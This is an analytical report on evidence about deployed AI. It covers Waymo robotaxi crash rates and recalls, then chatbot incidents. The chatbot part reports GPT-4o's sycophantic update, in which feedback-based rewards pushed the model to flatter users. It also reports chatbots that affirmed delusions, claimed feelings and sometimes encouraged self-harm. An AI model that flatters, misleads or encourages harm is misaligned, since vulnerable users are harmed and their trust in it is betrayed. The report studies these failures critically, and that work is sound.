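Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as people. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The method is the same as for rare harm in chatbot trials. At this rate r, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% at

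n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo had almost reached this distance by June 2026. But the distance is sufficient only if nobody dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

The required distance also depends on the benchmark. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is a national average that includes freeways. On surface streets in Waymo's areas, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate counts drivers instead of deaths, so a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. With this benchmark, the required distance would be 136 million miles without a fatal crash, and about six human drivers would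 have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance. Waymo may therefore have driven far enough for a first answer, but reaching one requires a published count of its fatal crashes and a benchmark adjusted to its routes.

A fleet much safer than human drivers could easily fail Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet with half that rate would average 1.5 deaths and have only a 22% chance of causing none.

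Waymo also updated its software many times over those miles, more than a third of which date from the first half of 2026. It pools the versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Jang's paper on insurance pricing treats each new version as a change in the risk itself. It also finds that past crashes in a city should count for only 12–46% of the estimate for that city, with the rest coming from wider experience. An estimate for a new city has to rely on wider experience alone.

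Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one driver in each crash with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that people now cause. The simulation cannot show deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because it includes only crashes between human drivers.

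### Tesla, Cruise and Zoox

Nobody can rank Waymo's competitors by crashes per mile, because US companies must report crashes but not mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that it is impossible to know how common crashes are for the others.

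In the IIHS sample, Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported to the police. Its crash rate was about the same as the human average if it drove 10 million miles during the sample period, and about twice the average if it drove 5 million. Zoox had ten crashes that a person might have reported, but the federal reports list none of them as driverless.

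Tesla does not appear in the IIHS data. 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report based on the electric-car site Electrek, says Tesla had driven 380,000 driverless miles by late July 2026. Over that distance, the IIHS rates imply about 0.5 police-reportable crashes for a fleet as safe as Waymo's and 1.5 for human drivers. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of having no such crashes, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence that Tesla's fleet was safer. Tesla owners drive many more miles with driver assistance, but those miles cannot substitute for driverless ones because a human supervises the car and can prevent a crash.

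Comparing types of crash does not require mileage, so Jang could include every company. Two differences from human drivers appeared under every definition Jang tried. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, and so did crashes in which one car turns across another's path. The result for turning crashes is less certain because it depends on how the language model read the descriptions. Neither result can be used to determine which company crashes more often, since one kind of crash can become a smaller share because another has become more common.

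Companies also fill in the same federal form differently. When a car has no human driver on board, Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Filtering the 2021–2024 reports for "none" therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and only one from all other companies combined. Tows are also a poor guide to severity, because companies often tow a driverless car that cannot continue by itself, even when the damage is slight. A tow truck took away only the driverless car in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159.

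Federal reports and police reports grade injuries on different scales. Researchers quoted in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) called for common standards because of this and other mismatches. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contact. This brings the data closer to police records but makes counts from before and after the change hard to compare. Waymo (2025) had to adjust how it processes its own data because of the change.

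### What the crash counts leave out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has not driven enough on freeways for a separate one. It therefore cannot be used to assess the failures that led California to bar Waymo from freeways. It also includes no cities that get much snow. The IIHS comparison has the same gaps and does not adjust for the kind of street. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes it counts were on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe.

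Crash statistics include a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, runs a red light or passes a stopped school bus only if it also crashes. They also omit near misses, which are far more common than crashes and could give earlier warning of a problem.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, or a cyclist swerves to avoid it and falls, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA but does not count it in the comparison. Police data on human drivers exclude such crashes too, so the omission is consistent. But the comparison therefore misses harm that a car causes through other people's reactions to it, and driverless cars could cause more of that harm than human drivers without any change in their measured crash rate.

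## Incident reports and recalls of driverless cars

Most of what the public knows about driverless cars' mistakes, especially those that cause no crash, comes from recalls, official investigations and the press. A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with NHTSA, even if every car has already received a software update that fixes it. The company writes the filing, so it gives the company's account of what went wrong.

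Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over how its cars responded to people or to unusual roads.

| Filed | What the cars did | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved off while a school bus still had its stop signals on | 3,067 | Software update, completed November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
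| June 2026 | Drove into freeway work zones | 3,871 | Software update, completed June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, completed November 2026 |

The November count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and the others come from Waymo's filings. Press reports give different totals partly because the fleet grew during the year.

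### Misread signals from school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop and wait when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped at first, then drove across the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation into the incident that October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought there had probably been other such incidents, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

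Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus, and so had evidently detected it, could treat itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the road. The rule about not blocking buses had not caused this error before the release. Waymo does not describe the tests the release passed, but a test that ended when the car stopped for the bus would have missed the error.

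Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district said that five violations came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the problem was under control. Some of those cars may not yet have been updated, but that cannot explain a further violation on 1 December, reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had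 complied with the district's request to stop driving at certain times.

A later incident followed a mistake by a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate companies. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

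In this incident, the car stopped and asked for help, as an uncertain system should. Plaut's proposal that a system should seek help in unfamiliar situations depends on the helper being right. The incident also shows why it is hard to judge a remedy by the number of violations. The November update may have stopped cars from factoring in whether they were blocking the bus, while other faults, including human errors, continued to cause the same violation.

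On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

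The update could have reduced violations even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 10 violations in the nine weeks between the faulty release and the completed fix, and 15 in the next 25 weeks of school, the weekly number would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.6. The rate per car would have fallen further because the fleet was growing. But the update was at least insufficient, because cars continued to pass stopped buses after Waymo had told NHTSA that it had fixed the defect.

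### Misread signals from police

Police officers can overrule road signs and traffic lights, often with gestures. One of the November recalls followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most people would assume the last instruction still held until they could see the officer again, but the car apparently stopped following it. A test in which the officer stayed in view would not have caught this failure.

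Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Too little time has passed since then to tell whether the update works.

On the same day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass the Highway Patrol's traffic break. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked it, as Rivers describes. This mainly endangered anyone ahead, since workers clearing debris may step onto a road they believe the police have emptied. The hand-signal update was for intersections, so this incident is weak evidence about whether the update was sound.

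Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, treats the incident as an example of driving as social behaviour. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. An experienced driver can often respond sensibly to an unfamiliar signal from an officer. Waymo had prepared for freeways partly by working out protocols with the Highway Patrol, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. It is unclear whether those protocols covered traffic breaks, but the car did not handle this one correctly.

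### Unfamiliar scenes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The company told Paoletto (2026), for *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that its cars had already driven on California freeways for years. It had also simulated many freeway scenes, varying the conditions and the behavior of the car and other drivers. Its cars began driving into roadworks five months after the launch.

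In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into work zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

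Waymo said that some cars failed to recognise the work zone and others put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. For instance, a car might drive between two cones to keep clear of a lorry merging beside it. The June update addressed both faults and made the cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and allowed remote staff to help more. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

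The problem came back in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, a total of 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The comparison is rough, because a closed lane is not always a work zone and one incident may involve several cars. Waymo also does not publish its freeway mileage, so if its cars drove much further on freeways in the autumn, the June update may have lowered the risk per mile. The update did not end the behaviour, even though Waymo had issued a recall over roadworks and had changed its software, its maps of closures and its remote support.

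California's DMV then restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November under both of its permits, for public service and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the other areas with freeway rides, and Waymo had stopped those too by 17 November. Two days later, it filed the two November recalls. At the end of the month, it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and the DMV's restriction stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

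A similar sequence of events involving floodwater took place earlier in the year. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on 20 April 2026 one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. Two months earlier, Waymo had shown a simulated flood in a cul-de-sac, where a car would be moving slowly, but the defect it reported was on faster roads.

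Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe a final remedy. Hawkins reports in *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns* that Waymo paused all service in Atlanta and San Antonio in May because of flooded roads. Such limits can work well if forecasts and maps are accurate, but they protect people by shrinking the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive. The cars may be no better at handling an unpredicted flood.

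In the incidents involving school buses, the flood and at least some of the work zones, the car detected what mattered but drove on because its software gave more weight to something else. Testing whether a car can recognise a bus, a cone or deep water would not expose that error. Engineers would have to test whole encounters in which two reasonable aims conflict, and there are a great many possible pairs of such aims.

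A normally sensible driving rule can cause serious harm in the wrong situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is usually the right response to a minor crash. The robotaxi dragged the woman about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

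Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. According to the California State Assembly, the state's DMV also accused the company of withholding video of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its permits for public service and driverless testing. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, before the company had returned to driverless service, so nobody learned how well the change would have worked on public roads.

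### Many cars failing at once

Of the 13 cars that entered work zones in the spring, 12 did so on two dates. Cars that share software and maps are likely to misjudge the same cones in the same way, so we learn less about the software from these 13 cases than we would from 13 separate mistakes in different places. If the first car to enter a closure or a remote assistant recognises the mistake, the car could warn the rest of the fleet, a remedy that human drivers lack.

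On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city, and driverless Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going, and so many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late.

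A small excess of requests can cause this. Suppose the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. The backlog grows by two every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait six minutes for an answer. Each car's request is reasonable on its own, and a test with one car and one dark signal would show a short pause. The delay also makes traffic worse, which can lead to more requests.

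Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Only another large power cut would fully test that change. The June remedy for work zones increased the use of remote assistance. That should help when a single car is in trouble, but it could add to the backlog when an earthquake or a flood leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once.

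### Failures in ordinary traffic

Some incidents happen in fairly ordinary situations. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

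Waymo said its car braked as soon as the child began to appear and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That is a good argument about reaction time, but NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been driving more cautiously before the child appeared.

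The initial speed could have made all the difference. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance. Here, it fell by at least

17² − 6² = 253

so a car that began braking at the same place from √253 ≈ 15.9 mph would have stopped just short of the child. The reported speeds are approximate, and the child was also moving, so this does not show that going one mile per hour slower would have prevented the collision. It does show that reacting quickly and driving slowly enough are separate skills, and that Waymo's figures concern only the first. A careful driver might have slowed on seeing the crossing guard and the parked cars. NHTSA is also looking at how the cars are meant to behave around schools and what the Waymo did after the impact.

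Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision, has also had trouble with ordinary traffic rules. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving in the wrong direction. In each case, the software made an error that the driver corrected too late or not at all, so the reports are evidence about the software and driver together.

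### Whether a foundation model caused the error

Public filings seldom show whether a foundation model was responsible. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its recalls over school buses, floods and work zones. Elsewhere, the forms describe what the car did and give little or no indication of which part of the software was involved.

The strongest hint that a foundation model contributed to a fault is in the school-bus filing, which traces the fault to a new method of predicting what other road users will do. Waymo's current design uses a large trained model for such predictions, but Waymo does not say whether the method in the September 2025 software was part of that model, or whether the error lay in the predictions or in the rule that used them. Waymo writes that the system "reasoned" that it should move off, but engineers also use that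 word for ordinary code, so it does not show that a language model was involved.

The work-zone incidents are harder still to attribute. A car could miss a closure because its sensors failed to identify the cones, because its vision-language model misread the scene or was too slow, or because its map was out of date. The attempt to pass the traffic break does not show that the model was at fault either, since the model might have read the scene correctly and another part of the system might have outweighed its output. In the January school-bus case, a person rather than the model gave the wrong answer.

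Waymo could narrow down which component caused an error by replaying the incident in simulation, changing one component at a time and checking whether the car still makes the error. It may well have done so, since its safety committee halted freeway driving in May to look for root causes. The public has only the short descriptions, so these incidents are evidence only about whole driving systems that contain foundation models.

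### What incident reports can establish

A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, but repeated cases are more informative, especially after a company has announced a remedy. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after one update and kept entering closed freeway lanes after another, so fixing the fault that Waymo had identified was not enough to stop either behaviour.

It is much harder to tell how often such failures happen, partly because organizations count incidents differently. Waymo counted 12 citations related to its school-bus defect, the Austin district counted 19 violations, and NHTSA's summary in November 2026 listed eight citations from the same district. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, combines the 13 work-zone entries of that spring into a single record. These counts may all be correct, since a citation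 is not the same as a violation and one software fault can produce many of each.

Detection also varies from place to place. The Austin school bus in the January case had stop-arm cameras that record passing vehicles. In a city without them, a robotaxi could pass just as many buses and leave no record unless somebody filmed it or the company reported it. People are also more likely to film a driverless car behaving oddly than a human driver doing the same.

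The other missing number is how often the cars faced each situation. Waymo's 19 violations in Austin would be a failure rate of 1.9% if its cars met 1,000 stopped school buses, but about 0.1% if they met 20,000. Comparing the cars with people would require the same rate for human drivers on the same streets, which is not zero, since five of them passed the bus on 12 January. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the December recall. If Waymo published that comparison, with the number of buses its cars had met, the public would learn far more than from another count of violations.

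## Chat logs and incident reports from deployed chatbots

Chatbot companies can search their users' conversations to learn how often a situation arose and how the chatbot responded. Outsiders rarely can, so the public evidence on how chatbots behave in use comes mainly from the companies' own accounts, studies of selected chat logs, and claims in lawsuits.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

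OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's training data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

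A small change in the balance between signals can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w

At w = 0.3 the candid reply wins, and at w = 0.5 the flattering one does. Training then pushes the model towards whichever reply scores higher. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

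The update generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

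By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

This is the clearest example of an evaluation gap in dialogue. An A/B test is closed-loop and uses real people, so it avoids the main weaknesses of scripted conversations and simulated users. It failed here because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with. Testing more users would only have measured approval more precisely. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

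### Small percentages of very many users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what percentages of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put its weekly users at 800 million, which lets readers convert the percentages into numbers of people.

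| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The yearly totals are unknown. They would not be much higher than the weekly figures if mostly the same people show these signs every week, but they could be many times higher if most of the people are different each week.

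The figures show how many people could be affected if ChatGPT handles such conversations badly. They are not counts of people it harmed, since any group of 800 million includes many people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and some of them may have received good advice.

The figures also depend on how well OpenAI's software recognises these signs. The share of users that it flags is

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

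where p is the true share of users with the problem, s is the proportion of them that the software detects, and f is the proportion of everyone else that it flags by mistake. If f were 0.07%, the software would flag 0.07% of users even if nobody had psychosis or mania. In other words, it could be right about 99.93% of unaffected users and still produce the whole figure by mistake. The true number could also be higher than the estimate. If the software made no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true share would be 0.14%.

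OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and it calls these figures initial estimates that may change materially. It does not give the error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimates are likely to be too high or too low.

### Conversations that could mislead users

Anthropic studied a broader set of problems in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions that should reflect their own values. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the potential for each problem as none, mild, moderate or severe.

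The most common of the three severe problems was severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. An overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

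In most cases the chatbot agreed with something the user already suspected, such as a plot by relatives or colleagues, rather than inventing the false belief, and the user then built on its agreement. In most groups of these conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on. This resembles the spirals in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but with real users.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's words in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Typically, they had sent a message the AI drafted and later regretted it. These rates are probably too low, because users who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

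The ratings are less certain than the narrow statistical margins suggest. Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of the test cases, but on a four-level scale, a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level in all but the severe cases. The exact rate of severe cases depends on distinguishing "severe" from "moderate", which this measure does not test. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their rates as precise.

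They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to mislead got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because the user had not noticed it was false. Ratings were below average only when users had acted against their own values or judgement, which they often regretted. This supports OpenAI's explanation of its April update, since a reward based on thumbs would favour some of the conversations most likely to mislead people. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

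The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects does not fully explain this, because the share also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around June, but the rise was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. One possible explanation is that better models made fewer obvious mistakes, so people had less reason to rate technical conversations and personal ones made up more of the sample.

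### Logs from people who reported delusions

Random samples of conversations contain few severe cases and do not follow one person for long. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, some had already appeared in news stories, and one had died by suicide.

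The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages per person. GPT-4o was the chatbot in 81% of the conversations. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, drew up a list of 28 features and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check each message for these features.

About half of the chat histories involved supposed scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that the AI was conscious. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and described the user or the user's ideas as hugely important in 37.5%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages.

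Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such replies may keep people talking. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation may both write more and become more affectionate, which could also explain the difference.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often they encouraged the user after messages about violence towards others.

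The study by Moore and colleagues has no comparison group and leaves out logs that showed no delusions, so it cannot show which of the chatbots' behaviours are specific to delusional conversations. They report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but they count summarising what the user said as one such sign, and chatbots often do that in ordinary conversations too.

The researchers' checks also show that when software looks for rare kinds of messages, many of its flags can be wrong. Gemini flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers read them all and confirmed only 82. If users wrote about half of all the messages, the 51 mistakes were only about 0.03% of users' messages, yet they made up 38% of the flags. OpenAI estimated that just 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible psychosis or mania. Software that wrongly flagged messages at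 Gemini's rate would produce more false alarms than there are such messages.

Measured rates also depend on definitions. The 69 messages about suicide or self-harm are about 0.02% of all messages in the logs, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% for ChatGPT as a whole. A likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI also counted implicit signs, while Moore and colleagues set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. It seems unlikely that these 19 people raised the subject less often than the average user.

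### Safeguards in long conversations

In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it because users had led it to post racist messages. In February 2023, during a long conversation, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said long sessions could confuse the model and temporarily limited them to five turns each.

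In its post *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a related problem: its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, a model might correctly suggest a helpline at first but break its rules many messages later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) mentions the post, which OpenAI published on the day the teenager's family sued the company.

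A long conversation is riskier even if the safeguards do not weaken, because a small, constant risk per reply adds up over hundreds of replies. To show that safeguards weaken, researchers would have to find that the failure rate per reply rises during a conversation. Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages and claims of consciousness were much more common in longer conversations, but their data cannot show whether this happened because safeguards weakened or because users kept returning to these subjects.

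In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. It did not say whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If 5% of replies failed independently, about 92% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one failure. Under either reading, the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures.

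OpenAI also reported improvements in shorter exchanges. Clinicians reviewing difficult conversations found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. On OpenAI's automated test for psychosis and similar problems, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the update.

The clinicians' judgment is stronger evidence than the automated score, because OpenAI used the same definitions of a good reply to train the model and to compute that score. But pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations in their logs, though they had too few of these conversations to compare the two models. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these figures do not show how well its current models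 handle a crisis.

### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging wrongful death, negligence and the sale of a defective product. According to Fortune (2025), he first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it that he was thinking about suicide. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. He mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

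OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. A message that offers a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so the figure of 1,275 does not measure how often the chatbot said something harmful. A chatbot can also recommend help 100 times and still give a dangerous answer another time. The 377 flags suggest that detection was not the main problem. The system's response after detection matters more, as with the Waymo that stopped for a school bus and then drove on.

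The events that Fortune describes began in December 2024 and included a suicide attempt in March 2025. The version of GPT-4o released in April and later withdrawn therefore cannot have caused them, and restoring the previous version did not remove whatever risk that version already carried.

In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven more suits claimed that ChatGPT had driven people, some with no earlier mental health problems, to suicide or harmful delusions (Fortune, 2025). A California court then combined such cases into one proceeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' description of eight of them, including five about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The court's order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is procedural and does not rule on the claims.

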